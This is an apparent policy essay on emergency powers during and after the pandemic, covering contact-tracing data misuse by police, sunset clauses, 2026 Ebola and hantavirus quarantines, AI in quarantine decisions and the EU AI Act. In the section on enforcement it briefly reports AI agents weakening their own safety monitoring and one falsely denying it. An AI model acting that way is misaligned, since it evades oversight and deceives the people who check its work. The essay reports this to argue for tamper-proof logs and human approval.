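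The police are keeping the TraceTogether data from the May 2020 murder case indefinitely. In the 2021 debate, Balakrishnan had said that data used in an investigation would be deleted after the court proceedings. The government now argues that the police may have to disclose the data if someone challenges the conviction or sentence many years later. That is a good reason to keep it, since the data might help a wrongly convicted person. The law also allowed the police to keep the data, because the duty to delete covered the tracing systems and the copies that agencies used for tracing, but not copies in a police file. If the suspect did not have the app, it remains unclear what the file contains.

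The public has to trust that the rest of the data was deleted. About 10 million visitors also had to use Singapore's contact tracing systems between 2020 and 2022. Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) argues that an audit would help, since deleting data from servers is more complicated than moving a file to a desktop bin. In Wuxi, China, by contrast, an auditor and a notary watched the deletion.

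### Witnesses from restaurant and venue records

German law already banned police access to contact-tracing data, but police in Mainz got it anyway. Visitors to restaurants and bars used the Luca app to register their name, address, phone number and length of stay. In late November 2021 a man died in a fall after leaving a restaurant in the city, and the police looked for witnesses. The Local's *German police under fire for using Covid tracing app to find witnesses* (2022) reports that the city's health authorities gave them information on 21 people. To release the data, the authorities apparently recorded an invented infection at the restaurant, according to 9to5Mac's *Contact tracing app data misused by police* (2022).

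The National's *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (2022) explains that under federal law only health authorities could use the data. The prosecutors conceded that their request had no legal basis, expressed regret and promised to make staff aware of the rules. Since the request was already illegal, Germany needed a way to stop a health office from unlocking the records without a real case, such as checking each request against a positive test.

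In Western Australia, by contrast, the police had broken no law. The state's SafeWA app recorded people's visits to venues, and the state had assured them that it would use the records only for contact tracing. Police obtained the records twice to look for witnesses, after the shooting of a motorcycle gang leader in December 2020 and after a serious stabbing the following March, according to the Bay Post's *Top WA cop defends accessing tracing data*. The government asked the police to stop, and they refused. The premier said the police commissioner had told him that officers could lawfully access any information "unless it is expressly unlawful", as reported in iTnews' *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data*.

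Western Australia then passed its *Protection of Information* Act (2021), which came into force on 22 June 2021. The Act went further than Singapore's law by banning police access even in murder investigations. Anyone who used or disclosed the records for another purpose risked three years in prison, and courts could not admit them as evidence except in cases about the check-in rules. Whoever held a record normally had to destroy it after 28 days. But the police could keep using what they had already obtained through court-style production orders, so the Act did not undo the two disclosures that had prompted it.

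The Western Australian Act also covers paper registers and future epidemics, and it has no expiry date. The power to collect the data should end with the emergency, but a protection of this kind should remain in force.

Australia's federal parliament had already passed similar protections in 2020 for COVIDSafe, the national tracing app. The law firm Sprintlaw's summary, *Privacy Amendment (Public Health Contact Information) Act 2020*, describes criminal offences and deletion duties meant to encourage people to use the app. Because the law applied only to COVIDSafe data, a person in Perth could have two tracing apps on one phone whose data had very different protection from the police.

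### Do emergency powers persist?

The economist Robert Higgs argued in the 1980s that governments expand in a crisis and, like a ratchet, never fully shrink back afterwards. Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?* (2020), by the legal scholar Chrystie Swiney, applies the idea to the pandemic and names sunset clauses and independent watchdogs as the main defences.

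Swiney examined the emergency orders of nearly 60 democracies. More than 90% contained an end date, and the exceptions were Costa Rica, Hungary, Poland, Slovenia and the United States. The periods ran from seven days in New Zealand to two years in the United Kingdom, and most were between 15 days and three months. By 1 June 2020 nearly all the governments had extended their orders, New Zealand at least seven times.

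These extensions are weak evidence for a ratchet, because the virus was still spreading. Swiney's older examples are better evidence, though not all of them are right. Northern Ireland's special powers of 1922 were supposed to last a year but became permanent in 1933, and the British parliament repealed them in 1973, half a century later than planned. Britain's 1939 law against Irish republicans lapsed in the 1950s. Swiney wrongly writes that the British emergency measures of the early 1920s and 1939 against Irish republicans remain in force. In the United States, the Patriot Act of 2001 gave 16 surveillance powers an end date in 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed in 2020.

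Examples like these are also a biased sample, since people remember the emergency laws that stayed and forget the ones that ended. Several of the pandemic systems ended, including the EU certificate, TraceTogether and the NHS app. Governments can switch off software more easily than they can close an agency with staff and a budget, although De Vrieze and Read, two advisers on parliamentary governance, warned in 2020 that surveillance technologies might be difficult to reverse.

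However, Higgs claims that powers do not fully recede after a crisis, and some evidence supports this too. Israel's government turned to the Shin Bet again when a new variant appeared, and Guangdong introduced its residence code before it deleted its health records. Western Australia, by contrast, ended up with stricter privacy law than before the pandemic, which is the opposite of a ratchet. A handful of well-documented systems cannot show which outcome is more common worldwide.

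### Making renewal a real decision

A short expiry period limits how long a power can last after it is no longer needed. If the need ends at a random moment, a 21-day authorisation will run on for about ten days on average, and a twelve-month one for about six months. But this holds only if someone refuses the next renewal. Israel's authorisations lasted 21 days, but the government renewed them almost automatically until the Supreme Court intervened.

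Spain's experience in 2020 shows that frequent votes can matter. Its constitution limits a state of alarm to 15 days unless the lower house of parliament agrees to extend it. Support for the extensions fell from 321 of the 350 deputies in March to 177 in early June, and the government let the state of alarm end later that month. In October parliament approved a single six-month extension of a new state of alarm. A year later the Constitutional Court ruled the extension unconstitutional because it left parliament without effective control over the measure.

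A renewal vote works as a check when the people voting can realistically say no and have something to judge by. A clause could require the government to publish, before each vote, the number of people restricted, the share of them who were infected and the outcome of appeals. Israel's law came close to this, with weekly reports to parliament, but the government had no clear criteria for stopping. Singapore's law also lacked criteria and had no date that would force a decision.

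An expiry clause should also specify what happens to people already subject to the power, which the US law on home confinement failed to do.

### Preventing mission creep

Suppose the police want to know who was in a restaurant when a crime took place. What they could learn, and what stood in their way, depended on the system:

| System | What the police could get | What stood in their way |
|---|---|---|
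| SafeWA, before June 2021 | Records of who had visited | A promise |
| SafeWA, after June 2021 | The same records, normally for 28 days | A ban, with up to three years in prison |
| Luca | Names, addresses, phone numbers and length of stay | A ban, and encryption that a health office could unlock |
| TraceTogether and SafeEntry, from February 2021 | Visits to the building, and devices that had been near a given person | A limit to serious offences |
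| Exposure notification, as in the NHS app | Random codes on a phone, without names or places | The design |
| EU certificate | Nothing, because a check left no record | The design, and a ban on keeping data |

A promise is the weakest protection because it binds neither the police nor a later government. It can still help because breaking it can damage a government politically, which is partly why Singapore and Western Australia legislated within weeks of the disclosures. A statute can override police powers, but only if it does so explicitly, as both of those laws eventually did.

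Penalties would not have deterred the police in Western Australia or Singapore, because they had acted within their powers. Penalties also work only if somebody detects the offence. In Singapore the police promised that only officers of inspector rank or above could request tracing data, that the Criminal Investigation Department would approve each request, and that a log would record who had seen the data. Such a log can help catch an officer who looks up a neighbour, but it would not necessarily have exposed the Mainz request, which would have appeared as an ordinary inquiry by a health office. Somebody outside the agency also has to read the logs. One Singaporean member of parliament suggested an independent channel for complaints about misuse, but Balakrishnan left investigations to officials under the Government Data Office.

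Keeping data only on people's phones protects them less than it seems to. TraceTogether stored data this way, but the police could order a person to hand over the phone or token, and the government could link the records on it to names. Exposure notification is safer because a phone holds only other people's random codes. Police with two seized phones might in principle work out whether the phones had been near each other, but they could not identify a stranger from one phone.

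These technical limits have drawbacks for public health and for the people a system restricts. Because the NHS app was anonymous, nobody could correct a mistaken alert, and local health teams could not get data they wanted. Early deletion can also destroy the evidence that a wrongly restricted person needs for a claim. In Italy a shopkeeper had 120 days to seek damages, far longer than the 28 days that Western Australia kept its check-in records. A government could avoid most of this conflict by deleting movement records quickly and keeping only the order, with its date, the rule that triggered it and the result of any appeal. It could also give the person a copy of the evidence before deleting it.

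## More capable AI in emergency decisions

Most of the pandemic systems ran on rules that officials had fixed by 2021, before they could have used a language model to read a patient's file. By 2026 governments had access to much more capable AI. Yet in that year's two best-documented quarantines, for Ebola in Canada and hantavirus in the United States, officials do not appear to have used any scoring tool or model.

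### Quarantine without algorithms

In late May 2026 Canada announced a 21-day quarantine for people arriving from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where Ebola was spreading fast, and from Uganda and South Sudan. Xinhua's *Canada taking new border measures in response to Ebola outbreak* (2026) reports that from 20 July Canada also barred foreign nationals who had been in the Congo in the previous 21 days. Citizens and permanent residents could still return but had to undergo a health assessment and the quarantine. This was a blanket restriction, which a border officer could apply by asking where a traveller had been.

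A narrower rule was available that also needed no AI. Ebola spreads through body fluids, generally only after the infected person falls ill. *Aid workers say Canada's Ebola quarantine hinders response* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the European disease-control agency advised travellers from the Congo or Uganda to watch for symptoms and to quarantine only after a high-risk exposure. An accountant who had spent a week in a hotel there would have to quarantine for three weeks in Canada, but would not have to quarantine under the European advice.

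The Canadian government argued that its measures made an imported case less likely. But by 20 August, the quarantine had led at least 11 Canadians to cancel assignments with the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, while 23 had taken part in its Ebola work in the Congo. In May, as the football World Cup approached, Canada's health minister had said that "it's not a question of science" but of protecting people from the trauma of past outbreaks.

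The quarantine had an expiry date, but the government extended it twice. It first extended the measures by 30 days, to 28 September (Public Health Agency of Canada, *Government of Canada extends temporary border measures*, 2026), and then by another 60 days (Ritchie, *Canada extends travel restrictions linked to Ebola outbreak for 60 days*, 2026). Uganda had declared its outbreak over in July and South Sudan had reported no case by late August, but the September extension still covered both. On 27 November, the immigration department suspended visas and other documents for residents of the three countries for another 90 days (Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada, *Government of Canada extends temporary border measures*, 2026).

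The American case concerned individuals. In May 2026 the government flew home 18 passengers from the MV Hondius, a cruise ship with an outbreak of a hantavirus that can occasionally spread between people. It housed them in a quarantine unit in Nebraska and said publicly that their stay was voluntary. On 18 May, after at least two of them tried to leave, the acting director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention signed quarantine orders for two passengers (CDC, 2026). NPR's *American passenger feels 'betrayed' by federal order to stay in hantavirus quarantine* (2026) reports that the federal government had imposed mandatory quarantine only once before in about half a century, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic.

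One of the two, Angela Perryman, had no symptoms and wanted to isolate at home in Florida. The CDC extended her order to 21 June, the end of the 42 days in which symptoms can appear, and she asked for a medical review. Swenson and Stobbe (2026) report in *RFK Jr. overrules experts to keep hantavirus cruise ship passenger in quarantine* that the reviewer, Michael Bell, saw no need to confine her far from home. But federal officials required daily visits and round-the-clock surveillance for anyone who left, and Florida refused to provide them. On 15 June the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., overruled the review and kept her in Nebraska for the remaining six days. Lawrence Gostin, a law professor who helped shape the federal quarantine rules, had called the evidence for the original order very strong, but he called Kennedy's decision "an egregious violation" of her rights.

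The Federal Register's *Control of Communicable Diseases* (2017) sets out the rule that gave Perryman a reassessment and a medical review. She had notice, stated reasons and an expert reviewer, which is more than almost anyone had in the COVID cases. But Bell could only recommend, so the review changed nothing. A better algorithm would not have helped Perryman, whom FOX 13 Now quoted as saying she was "just a hostage", because the obstacle was a dispute between two governments over monitoring.

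Many American states have cut back their health powers. NPR's *Weakened public health powers raise outbreak risks* (2026) reports that more than half have changed them since the pandemic, and that at least 15 laws in 11 states restrict the declaration of health emergencies. Kansas and Utah limited quarantine and isolation powers, though ASTHO, the association of state health officials, points out that the Kansas health secretary can still order both. James Hodge, a health law professor in Arizona, told NPR that he was fine with the extra accountability. But some health departments have also lost staff and money, which gives them more reason to automate their work in the next outbreak.

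### Which COVID failures a better model would have prevented

The failures in the pandemic had four main causes: poor data, thresholds that officials set badly, deliberate misuse and a lack of review. A more capable model would help far more with some of these than with others.

| Failure | Main cause | Would a more capable model have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Lombardy's mistaken red zone | Poor data | Yes, but so would a simple count of blank fields |
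| Israeli orders to people on the wrong floor | Poor data | Partly, if it had more intrusive data |
| Chengdu's 450,000 yellow codes | Threshold | Only if officials had accepted a narrower rule |
| The NHS app's alerts of July 2021 | Threshold | Partly, but the app already held the data it needed |
| The risk limit for release from US prisons | Threshold | It might have ranked prisoners better, but the Attorney General chose the limit |
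| Zhengzhou's red codes for bank customers | Misuse | No, unless somebody outside the city had used it to check the codes |
| The invented infection in Mainz | Misuse | No, for the same reason |
| Moscow's fines for missed selfies | Missing review | Yes, but so would a clerk with the hospital records |
| Israel's unanswered appeals | Missing review | Yes |

A model cannot recover information that nobody recorded. In Chengdu, an infected person and a healthy one in the same grid square left the same kind of phone record, so no amount of reasoning about those records could tell them apart. The formula for positive predictive value shows how far the rule was from a defensible one. If officials want a share $v$ of the flagged people to be infected, the share of uninfected people they can afford to flag is

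$$f = \frac{s\,p\,(1-v)}{v\,(1-p)},$$

where $s$ is the share of infected people flagged and $p$ the share of the population infected. Suppose Chengdu had wanted one in twenty flagged people to be infected, roughly Israel's rate, and had accepted missing a tenth of its 27 cases. It could then have flagged about 460 uninfected people, or 1 in 43,000. The actual rule flagged about 1 in 44.

Closing a gap of that size would require much better data and officials who wanted it closed. Officials in Chengdu and Beijing had good career reasons to prefer flagging too many people over too few. If such officials had a precise ranking, they may simply set a lower cutoff and flag more people.

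### What more capable models change

A large model can combine whatever data it receives, including clinic notes, pharmacy receipts, work rotas and messages, while a fixed rule uses only the data its designers named. This allows narrower restrictions. For example, if a rota shows that a woman was at work across town when an infected man rode her usual bus, she is not ordered to quarantine.

The wider data also make it possible to mistake overlapping signs for separate evidence. Suppose that buying cough medicine, cancelling a meeting and writing to a doctor each double the odds that someone is infected. If the three signs were independent, they would multiply the odds by eight and raise a risk of 0.1% to 0.8%. But an ordinary cold can explain all three, so the true increase may be little more than double. A model can learn how signs overlap if it has enough examples, but there are almost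 none in the first weeks of a new disease. Greece's Eva system addressed this problem by testing travellers every day and learning from the results. Without such tests, a government would be guessing how much the signs overlap.

Using more kinds of data also makes an order harder to contest. A person can dispute a claim that she was on a particular bus, but a score built from hundreds of weak signs gives her no specific claim to dispute. A language model can write a fluent explanation for any result, but that explanation may not be the actual reason for the score.

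The gains from more capable AI look largest in appeals. A clerk who needs 12 minutes for each case cannot read every rota, bus ticket and doctor's letter in several languages, but a model can do so at any hour. In the earlier example, an appeals office received 4,000 appeals a day and its staff could decide 3,000. If a model released the 1,500 callers whose orders were plainly wrong, staff could decide the other 2,500 and no queue would form. If 1% of the people it released were infected, 15 infected people a day would go free by mistake. A person should make any refusals, because a wrong refusal keeps somebody confined.

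This calculation will change as people use the same models to write their appeals and, in some cases, to forge rotas. An office that decides cases on documents will need to check them against employers' records or offer a test instead.

Record-keeping should also improve, because software can easily save the data, model version and result for every decision. US prison staff did not do this when they scored by hand.

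The most serious change is in enforcement. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a multi-step task on its own, such as searching records, sending orders and alerting the police. In 2020 a government needed many people for this work, and some of them, including gate inspectors in Shanghai and the Shin Bet, were lax or reluctant. The officials in Zhengzhou followed their instructions, but investigators then had five people to question. One official with an agent could do the same work alone in an afternoon.

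An agent could also be stricter than a frightened junior clerk if its designers make it reject any red code that lacks a medical record. That protection depends on neither the agent nor its operator weakening the check. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases, disclosed by OpenAI in October, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done so.

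### When language models accept limits on rights

If software replaces the staff who might refuse, it matters which restrictions the software will accept. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, March 2026) tested eleven models on this question. It used GPT-4.1 to write 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right. The scenarios covered a minor and a severe restriction for each of 24 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, set in ordinary times, in an emergency over civil unrest and in an emergency after a natural disaster. Translation into seven more languages brought the total to 1,152.

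The researchers asked each model whether the government's action was acceptable. The model answered either with a number from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse) or with a paragraph that GPT-4.1 rated on the same scale. The findings below come mainly from the paragraph answers.

In ordinary times, most models rejected severe restrictions. They were moderately more accepting during civil unrest and much more accepting during a natural disaster. No scenario was set in an epidemic, but in one, the government makes people in shelters after a hurricane wear wristbands that track their movements, partly to prevent outbreaks of disease. Freedom of movement, which a quarantine limits, was among the rights the models were most willing to restrict. The presumption of innocence, which bears on who should have to prove a mistake, was among the rights they protected most.

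GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the same scenarios differently depending on the language of the question, averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. In an appeals office, two people with the same evidence could get different results because they wrote in different languages.

Instructions changed the models' answers even more. Samway and colleagues told the models to act as a staunch defender of either individual rights or government authority. In English, the average answers under the two instructions differed by 3.10 points, out of a possible 4. Gemma 3 27B was one of the models least accepting of restrictions, with an average of 2.27, but came close to 5 when told to defend authority. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at 2.4 in English under the same instruction but shifted much more in other languages.

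The study's models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently. They were also judging a short story, which is not the same as issuing an order. Four graduate students rated 20 of the scenarios and averaged 2.86, but they disagreed too widely to be a good benchmark for the models. The finding on instructions still matters most for emergencies, because the government would usually write the instructions, and a model's reluctance is a weak safeguard if the agency it is supposed to restrain can remove it with a one-sentence instruction.

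### Governing and completing a task

In November 2026 the leaders of the main AI companies argued in public over how much decision-making people should hand over to AI. Axios (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will give decision-making power to superintelligent AI and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, and Sam Altman of OpenAI both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

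Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

The distinction between tasks and governing is useful for emergency systems, but it does not settle how to classify them. Texting a patient's contacts is a task, while choosing how close and how long a contact must be is governing, because that choice decides how many people have to stay at home. An agent told to "keep the outbreak under control" is harder to classify, because it might widen the rule as cases rose, and each step would look like part of its task. Deciding one person's appeal is also a task for the ministry, but for the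 person at home, that decision carries all of the government's power over her.

### European law on AI in emergencies

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets its strictest duties for a list of high-risk uses. The list includes tools that help public authorities assess the health risk posed by a person entering a country, so it would probably cover a system like Eva. It also includes some tools that predict reoffending, and systems that prioritise emergency calls or patients. It does not name quarantine orders for people already in the country. Software that only checks whether a face matches a known person, as Poland's quarantine app did, is outside the biometric part of the list. The Act also does not treat rules written entirely by people as AI, so it leaves out most of the pandemic systems, even though a crude rule can confine half a million people.

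Article 14 requires AI systems for high-risk uses to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, resist trusting it automatically, override its output and stop it. These requirements alone would not have protected Lombardy from the error there, because the minister personally signed an order that relied on a wrong number.

A high-risk system must normally pass an assessment before anyone uses it. Article 46 lets a national authority allow a system into service for a limited period while the assessment is under way, for exceptional reasons that include protecting life and health. The authority may do so only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements. Police and civil protection authorities facing an imminent threat to life can start using a system before they have permission, provided they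 request it without undue delay. If the national authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results. Discarding the results could destroy evidence that a wrongly confined person needs, and the article does not say what happens to orders already sent.

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Phone tracking by a security service on behalf of a health ministry would probably not be exempt, since its purpose is public health. But Israel's government argued that fighting the epidemic was a national security interest, and the country's Supreme Court accepted this for the first weeks.

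None of the duties for listed high-risk uses is in force yet. They were to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. If an EU government deployed such a system this winter, the main constraints on it would be data protection law and its own courts.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) is a treaty that countries outside Europe can also join, but it binds only those that ratify it. It requires states to give people affected by AI enough information to contest decisions, and a way to complain to a competent authority. It has little detail on how quickly states must do this, and they need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security.

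### Emergency powers and standards

*The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, October 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that fear of catastrophic AI risks could make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency has occurred. Frazier is concerned with emergencies declared because of AI, but the same powers would let officials use AI on the public. Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026) summarises a related argument by two law professors that many American emergency powers have become "near-blank checks" for the executive.

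The pandemic gives Frazier some support, since several governments kept renewing powers that had clear end dates. But it also shows the problem with having no rules ready, as Israel had to improvise the rules for its phone tracking overnight. The sensible answer to Frazier's worry is for legislatures to decide before an emergency what an automated system may do during one, so that officials have less reason to declare an emergency early.

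In a 2026 commentary reported by CIDRAP's *Oversight, standards needed for ethical integration of AI into public health systems*, the physicians Terry Adirim and Amy Molten argue that industry-driven AI in its current state cannot be used responsibly in public health. They say agencies are adopting tools without adequate vetting, and they want each tool validated on the particular groups it will affect, with those groups involved. PATTERN's errors differed between racial groups, which supports their case for this kind of validation. But validation needs data, and little exists for a new disease. A government can check in advance how a model reads documents or treats different languages, but it will have to test the model's estimates of who is infected against results from the first day of use.

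Human approval can also come too late. *Transforming disaster risk reduction with AI and big data* (Chun, Octavianti and colleagues, 2024) recommends that a responsible scientist or manager make the final decision to issue a disaster warning. It also describes a 2021 flood in Germany that killed at least 117 people, partly because a warning app failed to notify residents. Automating flood warnings is easier to justify than automating quarantine orders, because people lose an evening to a false warning, compared with two weeks to a mistaken order.

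### Safeguards

Each of these measures addresses a failure that has already happened, and most would be worth having whether the system is a simple rule or a capable model.

1. Publish every rule and threshold, with the date of each change. Beijing's pop-ups and the cut-offs for US prisoners both changed without notice.
2. Make the system refuse any order that lacks a positive test, a contact record or another medical ground. Zhengzhou's bank customers had none of these.
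3. Publish the share of restricted people who turn out to be infected, and suspend the rule if it falls below a level set in advance. Chengdu would have had to stop after its first round.
4. Use the narrowest ground available, and release people on a negative test where tests exist. Canada's quarantine treated a hotel guest and a nurse on an Ebola ward alike.
5. End an order automatically if nobody decides the appeal within 48 hours. Many Israelis finished their quarantine before they got an answer.
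6. Let a model release people, but leave refusals to a person who has the power to lift the order. The community worker in Changsha could not undo a doubtful code, and Perryman's reviewer could only advise.
7. Check the data for gaps and implausible results before a restriction starts, and pause it when the affected region raises a specific doubt. Lombardy spent a week in the red zone because of a blank field.
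8. Give people without a phone an equivalent way through. China's codes shut out people who had never been classed as a risk.
9. Test the model in every language it will meet, and under instructions that push it towards severity. Samway and colleagues found that both could change its answers.
10. Keep the logs where neither the agency nor its agents can alter them, and have an outside body compare them with medical records. Such a comparison would have exposed the invented infection in Mainz.
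11. Require a named official to approve any change in whom the system restricts, so that an agent cannot widen its own task. Zhengzhou's investigators could punish the people responsible only because they could identify them.
12. Before each renewal, publish the figures on restrictions, infections and appeals, and say what will happen to people already under an order. Israel's renewals were almost automatic, and the US law on home confinement did not mention people already at home.
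13. Ban other uses by statute, and delete movement records quickly while giving people a copy of the evidence against them. Singapore's promise about its tracing data did not bind the police.
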